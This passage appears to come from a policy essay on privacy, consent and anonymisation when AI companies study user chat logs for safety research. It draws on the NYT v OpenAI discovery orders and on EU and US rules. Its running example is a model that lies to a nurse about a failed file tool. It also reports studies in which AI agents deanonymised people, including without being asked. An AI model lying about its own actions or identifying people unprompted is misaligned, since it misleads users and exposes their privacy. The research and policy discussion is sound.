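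The general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in late September 2025 under an agreement that Wang approved. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside and logs from accounts the publishers had flagged.

OpenAI thus faced opposite demands. The FTC had pursued Everalbum for keeping photos after promising to delete them, while a federal court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that people had deleted. A company can avoid deceiving users by stating in its policy that the law may require it to keep deleted sessions, but it can't promise that deleting a session will always erase it.

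### The order to produce 20 million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They expected to receive the whole sample, but OpenAI said it had offered a sample to be searched for relevant conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in de-identified form.

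OpenAI (2025) asked Stein to overturn that order, arguing that the conversations belonged to people who had no part in the case and no chance to object. Its software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it wasn't designed to remove private facts that don't identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or a journalist's investigation. The company also noted that Times reporters had identified a user from supposedly anonymous search queries that AOL released in 2006. Wang had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure, and OpenAI argued that its users deserved no less protection.

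OpenAI proposed a less intrusive method. Software would search the sample for keywords and for strings of words that matched the publishers' articles, and OpenAI would hand over the matches. For everything else, OpenAI would use classifiers to summarize how people used ChatGPT without revealing what they wrote. The publishers estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations reproduced their work, which would be about 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

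Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards were enough. The parties had cut tens of billions of logs to 20 million, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the data. She also found every conversation relevant, because those that copied articles supported the publishers' claims and the rest bore on OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for other purposes.

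She had the better argument on the last point, since OpenAI could hardly rely on how people use ChatGPT in general and then expect its opponents to accept its own classifiers' results. But OpenAI was right that a protective order still allows the first disclosure, in which opposing lawyers and experts can read strangers' conversations. Even after software had removed the nurse's name, her session would still show that she had epilepsy and had been dismissed.

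Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he rejected both the proposed search and the claim that production would invade users' privacy. OpenAI had relied on an appeals court decision that protected thousands of wiretapped conversations. Stein found that case different because the government had recorded the conversations secretly, while ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. He also found that no precedent required a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. In Europe, by contrast, a company that wants to study the same sessions has to consider less intrusive means first.

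### Redactions, 88 million more logs and a motion for sanctions

OpenAI had already produced the sample in December, with over 19 billion redactions. At a January hearing, Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. She called the redacted sample "unusable".

In the most recent reported order to hand over logs, on 9 March 2026, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million more conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the conversations as anonymous and recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Wang left the details of privacy protection to a confidential conference between the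 parties.

In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled evidence. In a sworn statement in May 2025, the company had said that it had no system for searching a large set of logs for particular content. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege in their motion that OpenAI had run such searches and held 78 million conversations it had already de-identified. These are probably most of the 88 million in the March order. The public version of the motion blacks out what OpenAI used the conversations for. OpenAI told the court that they were copies drawn from the same pool as the 20 million and added no new source of data.

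The publishers also accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations during the case, including some that the May 2025 order required it to keep. They want the court to bar the company from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations and to find that OpenAI's logs contain substantial copying of their work. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. At the start of November, the parties were waiting for Stein to decide whether to settle the main copyright questions without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

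### Research archives as evidence

Logs prepared for research are in some ways easier for a litigant to obtain than raw records. OpenAI could argue that decompressing and cleaning old logs was slow and expensive, but this argument is much weaker for logs it has already cleaned. Wang also treated de-identification as a reason to think that disclosure would do users little harm. OpenAI told the court that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content. Any safety team that does the same and keeps the results creates a collection that a future opponent in court can request.

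A copyright owner, a regulator or a family suing over a relative's death could ask for sessions that a company kept to study lying, even if they have no interest in AI safety. If the company stores reasoning traces with the sessions, it should expect requests for those too, including the model's guesses about users. The Stored Communications Act might block some civil demands if it applies to chatbot companies, but OpenAI didn't invoke it in its brief to Stein.

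Some American researchers can refuse demands from courts and other authorities for identifiable, sensitive information about participants, because they hold certificates of confidentiality from federal health agencies. Researchers without federal money can also apply for a certificate, but only for health-related studies. A study of how chatbots respond to suicidal users might qualify, while a study of deceptive model answers about spreadsheets probably wouldn't.

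Keeping less data is the most reliable protection. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in reference to OpenAI that a company that cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much in the first place. For the nurse's session, a researcher could keep a one-line verdict, the failed call and a short passage of the trace.

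This has a scientific drawback, because nobody could later check whether the researcher had judged the session correctly or search it for a failure that people hadn't yet thought of. The company also has to set its deletion schedule early. Once it can foresee a lawsuit or an investigation, it must keep whatever may be relevant, even if it had told users that the data would be deleted in 30 days.

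## Consent, and research without it

Asking the nurse for permission would remove several legal obstacles. Her explicit consent would let a company in Europe study the sentence about her epilepsy, and an American company that asked first would be much less likely to break a promise to her. A company may think it already has her permission because she has never turned off the account setting that lets it use her chats to improve its models.

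Valid consent has five parts under research ethics and European law. The company has to give the user the relevant information, and the user has to understand it. The user must also agree to something specific, do so freely, and be able to withdraw later.

### The settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI trains its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

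Anthropic used to train only on chats from users who had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced a new training setting and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic describes this as putting users in control. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* classifies it as a move to opt-out consent. That fits the policy's wording better, because Anthropic may train on chats "unless you opt out" in the version quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

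Google's setting for its Gemini chatbot is called Keep Activity. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in summer 2026, lists "model thinking steps" among the data Google collects, so a careful reader could learn that the company collects information about the model's reasoning. The equivalent list in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* includes prompts and uploaded files but does not mention reasoning traces.

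The table compares personal accounts. The storage periods for Claude come mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On | On | On |
| How long chats stay | Until the user deletes them | Up to 5 years in de-identified form if the setting is on, 30 days if it is off | 18 months, or 3 months, 36 months or indefinitely if the user prefers |
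| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Gone within 30 days, except for flagged chats and legal needs | Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years |
| What turning the setting off protects | New chats | Earlier and new chats, but not from training already under way | Future chats |
| Private mode | Temporary Chat, kept for up to 30 days | Incognito chats, never used for training | Temporary chats, kept for 72 hours |

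Business customers usually get the opposite default. For example, OpenAI doesn't train on their data unless the organisation opts in.

### What opting out still permits

If the nurse had turned off the training setting before pasting in her letter, OpenAI's staff and contractors could still have read her chat for three of the four reasons the company lists: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or troubleshooting, and handling legal matters. Opting out removes only the fourth, improving its models. An employee fixing the tool that failed to open her spreadsheet, for example, could probably still read her session as troubleshooting. OpenAI also reserves the right to de-identify personal data and use them for research, and its US policy doesn't make this depend on the training setting. Deployment Simulation followed a stricter rule and used only opted-in sessions, but OpenAI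 could relax that rule without changing the policy.

If she had used Gemini with Keep Activity off, Google would still have kept her chat for 72 hours, and human reviewers could have read it to protect Google, its users or the public. Turning the setting off also doesn't stop Google from using chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Sending feedback about the lie would undo much of her opt-out, because Google would collect the feedback along with up to the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploaded files, and could keep what its reviewers had seen for three years.

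Anthropic's exception comes closest to naming safety research. Even after a user opts out, the company may use chats flagged for safety review, and the clause that ConductAtlas quotes lists "advance AI safety research" among the purposes. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* confirms that flagged chats are exempt from the opt-out. The company keeps chats for up to two years when its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy, and keeps the safety scores for up to seven. But these systems look for users who break the rules, for example by planning a scam. In the nurse's session the model misbehaved, not the user, so the exception probably wouldn't cover her chat.

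Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required everything customers send to or receive from its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days, with safety review, and customers cannot opt out. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models. It mainly affects business customers because it did not change the terms for consumer plans.

### Testing the setting as consent

Information about how developers use chats is hard to find. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, though the evidence for Amazon was a notice inside its chatbot, because its written policies didn't address the subject. Working out OpenAI's practices took six documents, and nearly every company disclosed practices in secondary pages that its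 main privacy policy left out. The study covers only disclosures, so it can't show what the companies do. But consent depends on disclosure, and a user who read all six OpenAI documents would still not learn that a researcher might open her session to study lying.

Few users read even one privacy policy. King and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that reading all the policies a person encounters would take hundreds of hours. A setting labeled as improving the model surely makes users think of better answers before they think of research on deception, but that is my guess and a poor basis for policy. A company could cheaply find out whether users understand the setting by asking a sample of them what it permits.

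The setting is also too general, because a single switch covers training, product testing and whatever the company counts as research. The nurse might be happy for software to count failed tool calls but not for a stranger to read her dismissal letter, and she can't allow one without the other. Companies do ask separately when they want people to take part in a study directly. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists a July 2026 change that adds a description of the data the company collects from volunteers in its studies, surveys and interviews. Yet reading the nurse's session could reveal more about her than an interview would.

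Whether the choice is free depends on what users lose by refusing. At OpenAI and Anthropic they lose little. At Google, a user who turns Keep Activity off loses each chat after 72 hours, as TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* points out, and can't connect Gemini to Google Workspace. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a company can't make consent to research a condition of a service that doesn't need the research. The draft also advises against relying on consent where an imbalance of power leaves any doubt that people can refuse, and gives research on unemployed people as an example. The nurse has just lost her job. The imbalance is milder with a chatbot company than with a job centre, because the company has no say in whether she gets another job, but she is not at her most careful when she clicks through a settings screen.

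Withdrawing consent works best at Anthropic, where turning off the training setting also keeps a user's earlier chats out of future training. No company promises to remove a chat's influence from a model it has already trained. Users can withdraw from a safety study more easily, since a researcher can delete one session from a dataset, but only while the company can still tell whose session it is. Once OpenAI has de-identified a chat and separated it from the user's account, deleting the original doesn't remove the copy.

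The setting therefore shows the company who has objected, but it is poor evidence that everyone else has agreed. In Europe, Google relies on legitimate interest rather than consent for research that improves its services and benefits the public, and uses consent for features such as voice recognition. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the Stanford team from the policy study wants companies to train only on chats from people who have opted in.

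### Broad and dynamic consent

A company that wanted real consent would have to decide how often to ask for it. With broad consent, people agree once to an area of research, before anyone has planned the individual studies. With dynamic consent, researchers ask again for each new project.

The EDPB illustrates broad consent with a hypothetical network of university hospitals that shares patients' records for research. Patients consent to research in a list of medical disciplines, and the network asks them again before adding another. The hospitals collect new data for five years and then need fresh consent to collect more. An independent ethics committee has to approve each project, and patients can subscribe to a newsletter about the studies.

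For a chatbot, the area might be "research on how AI models mislead their users". That is specific enough for the nurse to picture and still leaves room for a team that doesn't yet know which kinds of lie it will find. The company would also need to publish what it was studying and check that each project stayed within what users could reasonably expect.

Dynamic consent suits smaller studies in which people read whole sessions. If software found 300 sessions where the model had lied about a file, the company could write to those users, explain the study and ask to read their sessions. The nurse would learn from the message that the model had misled her, which might matter more to her than the study. But software would have to scan her session before the company knew to ask, and people who get such requests every week will soon stop reading them. The EDPB recommends dynamic consent mainly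 for long projects where researchers and participants are in regular contact, and few chatbot users have such contact with a safety team.

The draft allows a combination. A company could use broad consent for automated counts and ask again before a person reads a session.

### What users find acceptable

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues tested which conditions make people more willing to accept the use of their chats. They showed 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an organisation had received the person's conversations. Seven details varied at random, including who received the conversations, why, and whether the user had known. Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them, both on 100-point scales.

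| Change to the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User neither asked nor told, instead of asked in advance | −4.15 | +2.42 |
| User told, instead of asked in advance | −0.37 (not significant) | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Identifying details left in | −2.03 | +2.33 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.36 | +1.12 (not significant) |
| Purpose is studying AI's risks to society, instead of improving user experience | +0.41 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
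| Recipient is a big technology company, instead of a hospital | +1.28 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |

The study did not detect participants making any allowance for a good cause, though safety researchers might expect them to. The margin of error on the AI-risk result runs from about −1.7 to +2.5 points, so a small effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

The significant effects are also small. In a scenario where a hospital had asked for consent in advance and received anonymised conversations, the predicted appropriateness score was only about 41 out of 100. Consent and anonymisation made sharing more acceptable, but not enough for the average participant to find it acceptable.

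Tran and colleagues emphasise the value of asking people first, but their figures support only the narrower conclusion that people dislike not being told, since telling them scored about as well as asking them. The scenarios left out whether the person agreed when asked, which may have hidden some of the benefit of consent. They also involved sharing chats with another organisation. People may feel differently about researchers at the company that already holds the chats, although the protests against Evernote's plan to let employees read notes suggest that some would still object.

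### People named in someone else's session

Even perfect consent from the nurse would cover only her, and not her manager or the colleagues on the rota.

The same problem arose around 1999, when a father read a questionnaire that a twin study at Virginia Commonwealth University had sent to his adult daughter. It included questions about her relatives' health, including his. He complained, and federal regulators concluded that the university's review board should have considered whether the relatives were research subjects too. By the same reasoning, a researcher who studies the dismissal letter with the manager's name in it may have two subjects, the user and the manager, and only the user has accepted any terms.

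AI companies tend to leave it to the customer to get permission. OpenAI tells organisations that by sharing data with it, they confirm they have the appropriate permissions. This may help settle who is to blame later, but it doesn't mean that anyone asked the manager for permission.

Anthropic's *Model training notice* addresses people who don't use its products but whose details may appear in its data. The purposes it lists include research into how models behave, and Anthropic decides how long to keep the data partly by how long it needs to "investigate, reproduce or explain a model's behavior". These people can object or ask for deletion, though Anthropic warns that these rights are limited. To use them, the manager would first have to suspect that the nurse had pasted the letter into Claude.

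The company can't easily ask the manager for consent either, because asking might reveal that the nurse was disputing her dismissal. A study of her session therefore needs a justification other than consent for using information about the other people mentioned in it. Researchers should remove the manager's details unless they need them, which they seldom will.

### Consent bias

People who let a company use their sessions may differ from those who refuse. Researchers call the resulting error consent bias. Users who opt out may be more careful about privacy or use the chatbot for more sensitive matters, and a model could behave differently in those conversations.

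The size of the error depends on how many people refuse and how different their sessions are. If a share *q* of sessions is opted in, and the failure rate is *a* in those sessions and *b* in the rest, the overall rate is *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*. Suppose the model lies about its tools 200 times per 100,000 replies in opted-in sessions and 400 times in the others. If 80% of sessions are opted in, the true rate is 240, and an estimate from opted-in sessions alone is too low by a sixth. If only 10% are opted in, the true rate is 380, and the same estimate is too low by almost half.

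A setting that is on by default gives researchers a more representative sample because many people never change it, but for the same reason, leaving it on is weak evidence of consent. Requiring people to opt in would solve the consent problem but might make the sample less representative.

The figures above are invented, but consent bias can be severe in practice. A Canadian stroke registry tried to get written consent from every patient, but enrolled only 39% of eligible patients in its first phase and 51% in its second (Tu et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2004). Of the patients who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those who didn't, so a study of only the consenting patients would have made strokes look far less deadly. Many of the missing patients were too ill to be asked or had already left hospital. Chatbot users are easier to reach, but outsiders have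 no comparable figures for them.

### Research that is exempt from consent rules

One of the main reasons research rules sometimes allow studies without consent is that asking for it can bias the results. The Common Rule exempts some studies and lets review boards waive consent in others. It rarely binds a company that studies its own logs, but it is the most developed American standard such a company could adopt.

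The exemption for secondary research covers existing information in certain cases. One is when the information is publicly available, as WildChat would be. Another is when the researcher records the information so that nobody can readily identify the people it concerns, and doesn't contact them or try to re-identify them.

Under that second condition, an employee could read the nurse's whole session without her consent if he wrote down only that the model had lied about a failed file tool. The condition limits what he records, so it would not stop him from reading more than he needed out of curiosity. If he copied the dismissal letter into his dataset, he would probably lose the exemption.

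Unfortunately, the ban on contact means that a researcher using this exemption couldn't write to tell the nurse that the dates might not match after all. Someone outside the study would have to tell her.

### The five criteria for a waiver

If a study isn't exempt, a review board can waive consent when the study meets all of the Common Rule's criteria.

| Criterion | A study of the nurse's trace |
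|---|---|
| The study involves no more than minimal risk | Likely if two researchers read it on a secure system, doubtful if contractors receive full copies |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | Doubtful, because the company has her email address |
| They could not practicably do it without identifiable information | Met for the parts of the trace that show the lie, but probably not for the letter |
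| The waiver will not harm her rights and welfare | Fails if she opted out or the company promised not to use her chats this way |
| Where appropriate, researchers give her relevant information afterwards | She should hear about the false answer, since she may have dropped an appeal because of it |

Minimal risk means that the likelihood and severity of harm are no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. Most sessions would meet this standard because they contain recipes and homework. If the nurse's session leaked, she could be embarrassed or lose a job, so the board would have to look closely at who can see it and how long the copy will be kept. A research archive that a court could order the company to hand over carries more risk than a one-line verdict.

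The Rule also prohibits boards from waiving consent for the use of someone's identifiable data if that person has refused broad consent under the Rule. Turning off a chatbot's training setting isn't formally the same, since the setting never asked for broad consent. But the user has refused something very similar, and a company that used a waiver to study opted-out sessions would defeat the purpose of asking.

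### "Could not practicably be carried out"

Companies and review boards are most likely to disagree about the second criterion. It can't limit waivers to cases where asking for consent is impossible, because researchers can almost always ask somebody, and the Rule's word is "practicably". But if it covered any study that consent makes slower or more expensive, nearly every study would qualify.

Official guidance falls between the two. In 2008, an advisory committee to the US health department advised boards not to base the decision solely on convenience, cost or speed. It accepted that consent may be impracticable if requiring it would undermine a study's scientific validity. Canada's national ethics policy similarly requires hardship that jeopardises the research, not just inconvenience.

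Cost is a weak reason for an AI company to skip consent. The stroke registry spent about half a million Canadian dollars on consent in two years because nurses had to find patients on hospital wards. A chatbot company can show a consent request to a million users at almost no cost.

Asking for consent shrinks the sample, but that is often a weak reason not to ask. If a model lies 200 times per 100,000 replies and half of the users refuse, a study that began with a million replies would still contain about 1,000 lies. The reason is much stronger when the failure is rare. If a company has found 12 examples of a dangerous behaviour and only a third of the users respond to the consent request, it has four left to study.

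Bias can justify a waiver, but the company should have to show that bias is likely. It could ask a random sample of 10,000 users for permission, then have software compare how often the AI lied in the sessions of those who agreed with how often it lied across the whole sample. If the rates were close, bias would be no reason to skip consent. This check would use the sessions of people who hadn't agreed, so it should produce only totals.

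Companies might also argue that people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. This is a fair concern about future sessions, but not about the nurse's, because a request for consent sent a month later can't change what she wrote.

Contacting people can also harm their privacy, and the American committee counted this as a possible reason for a waiver. A company that has already separated sessions from accounts would have to reconnect them to ask for consent. OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified data unless the law requires it, so it couldn't ask at that stage without breaking its own policy. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by asking before it de-identifies the data, and it shouldn't benefit from having de-identified first.

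A company that wants to print the nurse's trace as an example in a study could therefore practicably ask for her consent, and it should. A waiver is easier to defend when software counts lies across a million sessions, or when a study examines a handful of rare and dangerous failures.

### Who could grant a waiver

Under the Common Rule, an institutional review board can waive consent. A company that the Rule doesn't bind doesn't need such a waiver, and nobody there has the power to grant one. An internal committee can decide that a study is ethical without consent, but it can't exempt the company from the GDPR, California's wiretap law or a promise in its privacy policy.

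Such a decision still has value if the committee can refuse. A board under the Common Rule has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members can't review a study in which they have a conflicting interest, and the institution's managers can't approve a study the board has rejected. A company's internal reviewers normally only advise, and their employer may be waiting for the results before launching a product.

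One advantage of internal reviewers is that they know the systems. They can check whether the software really removes names, who has access to the logs, and whether a copy of the data exists elsewhere. An outside board that meets once a month might approve a study based on a reassuring description of a filter that doesn't work.

Review boards also vary in how independent they are. A commercial board depends on its clients' fees, and a company that dislikes one board's answer can try another. A university partner's board is less dependent on the company, though in Facebook's emotion study Cornell's board decided that the project wasn't its responsibility. The EDPB suggests that an oversight body for research under broad consent could include a participant representative as well as scientists and data protection experts. Such a representative would be more likely than an engineer to ask why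 the study needs the nurse's letter.

In the most credible arrangement, internal staff would test the technical safeguards and an outside board would decide whether to waive consent. The company would agree in writing that the board's refusal is final. It could use the same board for all its studies and publish how many waivers it requested and how many the board refused.

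## How far a session can be de-identified

A company that asks a review board to waive consent will probably promise to de-identify the sessions first. The company may mean that software will delete the nurse's name, that a code will replace her account number, or that nobody will be able to work out whom the session concerns. European data protection law stops applying only in the last case, which is very hard to achieve with a conversation that people can still read.

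### Removing identifiers, pseudonymising and anonymising

Removing identifiers means deleting details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. A company can say it has done this without establishing how well it worked.

To pseudonymise the session, the company replaces the user's account number with a code and stores the list linking codes to accounts separately. Researchers can then see that two sessions came from the same person without knowing who she is, and the company can still find her data if she asks to have it deleted. But the letter she pasted into the session could still identify her.

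Data are anonymous if nobody can identify the people in them by means reasonably likely to be used. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the chance of identification doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. The board also wants companies to avoid calling data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if someone could still identify people from them. AI companies use "de-identified" freely in their privacy policies, often without explaining whether people could still be identified.

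### EDPS v SRB and the company that keeps its logs

The same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed this in September 2025 in a case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, took charge of Banco Popular in 2017. It later invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and sent 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment had a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could connect the codes to names (Chiara, 2025, *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*). Several people complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would see what they wrote. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

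The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The Single Resolution Board (SRB) had shared pseudonymised comments with Deloitte, and if Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the commenters, the comments could be anonymous in its hands. The SRB still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty applies when an organisation collects the data, and when the SRB collected the comments, it knew who had written them. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, so an AI company would struggle to argue that a user's views in a session aren't about the user.

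If the company keeps the original logs, a coded copy of the nurse's session remains personal data for the company. Destroying the list of codes wouldn't change this, because an employee could search the logs for a distinctive sentence from the copy and find her account. Keeping the researchers away from the logs is a sensible safeguard, but it wouldn't change this either. The SRB staff who handled the comments couldn't see the names, but the agency as a whole could match names to comments. The company therefore still needs a legal basis for the study and an exception for the health data.

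The copy may not be personal data for a university that receives it. Chiara concludes that pseudonymised data can be non-personal for a recipient that can't undo the protection, can't identify people in another way, and doesn't pass the data to someone who can. The company would still have to tell users that it shares their data with such recipients. A contractor that labels sessions on the company's instructions is a processor, and in the EDPB's view a processor has to treat data as personal whenever the controller can identify the people in them. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, calls the EDPB's view striking because Deloitte was working for the SRB, a point the Court could not take into account.

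### The three European tests

The EDPB's draft, which was open for public comment until 30 October 2026, contains three tests for anonymity. The table applies them to the nurse's session after software has removed all names and account details.

| Test | Data pass if | The nurse's session |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | No unique combination of details relates to one person | Fails, because hardly anyone else shares her job, illness, dismissal and list of missed shifts |
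| No linkage | Nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person elsewhere | Fails, because the hospital has the same letter and rota |
| No inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person | Fails, because a colleague who recognised her would learn that she had disputed her dismissal |

A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and comes from the data, not from general knowledge. Suppose a study finds that models lie more often to worried users. Someone might conclude that a worried friend has probably received a false answer, but the study's results still wouldn't be personal data about the friend.

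A few details can make a record unique. PPC Land describes the draft's example of five patients who can all be told apart by sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis. A long session may contain dozens of such details.

Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the company has to investigate whether the failure allows anyone to single out or identify a person in practice, as the law firm William Fry explains. If a record is unique, the company asks whether someone could use it to distinguish the nurse from other people and treat her differently. If a record matches one in another dataset, the company has to consider what the two reveal together and repeat the tests on the combined data.

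The company can ask whether anyone at all could identify the nurse, which is simpler but stricter than the law requires. Or it can consider who might realistically obtain the data and what each of them could do to identify her. The EDPB gives the example of a research institute that keeps a table of diagnoses on a secure system. The patients' relatives could recognise them in the table, but the institute concludes that relatives are extremely unlikely to see it, even after a leak. An AI company could conclude the same about the nurse's manager if it kept her session in a locked archive, but not if it published the session in a paper, which the manager could read.

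This argument has limits. The draft treats a legal right to obtain additional information as a realistic means of identification, and restricting access to an archive may not keep it private, since OpenAI had to produce 20 million conversations in court. A university's contractual promise not to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal prohibition. A million sessions are also hard to anonymize, because if even one person remains identifiable, the company must treat the whole dataset as containing personal data unless it handles that person's record separately.

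The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* praises the draft's legal reasoning but calls the draft "a poor engineering standard" because it doesn't tell companies which technique to use or how often to retest. It also objects that the draft's list of possible attackers, from rogue employees to foreign intelligence agencies, encourages worst-case thinking. That objection is reasonable for a secure archive but much weaker for a published transcript, which any of those attackers could download.

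### HIPAA's list and its expert method

HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law that covers hospitals, doctors, health insurers and their contractors, provides two ways to de-identify a record. An AI company could choose to use either one.

The first is a list of 18 kinds of identifiers to remove:

- names, places smaller than a state, and dates more precise than a year
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
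- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers, web addresses and IP addresses
- fingerprints and similar biometric data, and full-face photographs
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The list has a few refinements, such as an exception for the first three digits of a postcode in populous areas. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use what remains to identify the person.

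Software can check most of this list, so applying it takes little work and gives predictable results. But the nurse's occupation, illness and dismissal could all stay in, although together they reveal more about her than a fax number would. Following the list would also mean removing every date from the letter and the rota, so a researcher could no longer check whether the dates in the two documents matched.

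Under HIPAA's other method, an expert in statistics must conclude that the risk of identification is very small, given who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. The expert could keep the dates if access were restricted enough, or remove the nurse's occupation even though it isn't on the list. This method suits free text much better than the list does, and it resembles the EDPB's approach. However, HIPAA sets no numerical limit for "very small", so the result depends heavily on the expert's judgement.

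A record that meets HIPAA's de-identification standard may not be anonymous in Europe. HIPAA lets a hospital keep a code for re-identifying the record later, but under EDPS v SRB the record would remain personal data for a hospital that kept the code.

### From AOL and Netflix to AI agents

The AOL release of August 2006, which OpenAI cited in court, contained about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia who had searched for local services and for people who shared her surname. Later that year, Netflix released about 100 million film ratings for a programming contest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov found that eight ratings with approximate dates could single out 99% of the subscribers in the data, even if two of the ratings were wrong.

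These attacks took skill and patience, which protected most people in practice. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents had removed that protection. Agents received a few of one Netflix user's ratings, with errors added, and had to find that user among 1,000. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method. Claude 4.5 did worse than the original method, at 53.3%.

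The team chose 40 of about 1.6 million AOL search histories because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and left out any in which users had plainly named themselves. An agent with web access identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. This one-in-four rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general, because the team picked histories that looked promising.

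Ko and colleagues also built artificial cases in which the agent had an ordinary analytical task and no instruction to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 still linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A company that gives a model grader access to other data about its users should therefore check that the grader doesn't name people while looking for lies.

Interviews resemble chatbot sessions more closely than film ratings do. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews that an AI had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a model to find the 24 scientists who mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications that matched their descriptions, and found the right one for six of them. Some of these publications were dissertations,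 which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

Li reported the results to Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". That defence is reasonable if the participants understood the risk, but the AI interviewer had assured those in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

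Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified nine of 33 scientists in the same collection, although they couldn't be certain every match was right. They also tested an agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they already knew. The agent searched the web for each person using summaries of their posts, with names and links removed. It correctly identified 226 (67%), and 90% of the names it proposed were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users had publicly linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

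In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, to test more cases with known answers. They removed direct identifiers and tested how often 15 combinations of models and settings could name the person. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three models that anyone can download did so in 15% to 28% of interviews without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. For the six strongest combinations with web access, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct.

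All these samples favour the attacker. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and verified matches for only 43 (3.4%). The nurse may well be safe from a stranger with a search agent, because she has no dissertation to find and her dismissal probably isn't online. But a colleague wouldn't need an agent to identify her, and these experiments didn't test what a colleague could do.

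### Why free text resists redaction

Software that looks for identifying details in a session can easily miss some. A nurse might give her age as a number in one message and mention in another that she started school in the year of a famous flood. A file name in a tool's error message may include the ward. The model may change "epilepsy" to "her seizures" in its trace, so a search for "epilepsy" misses it.

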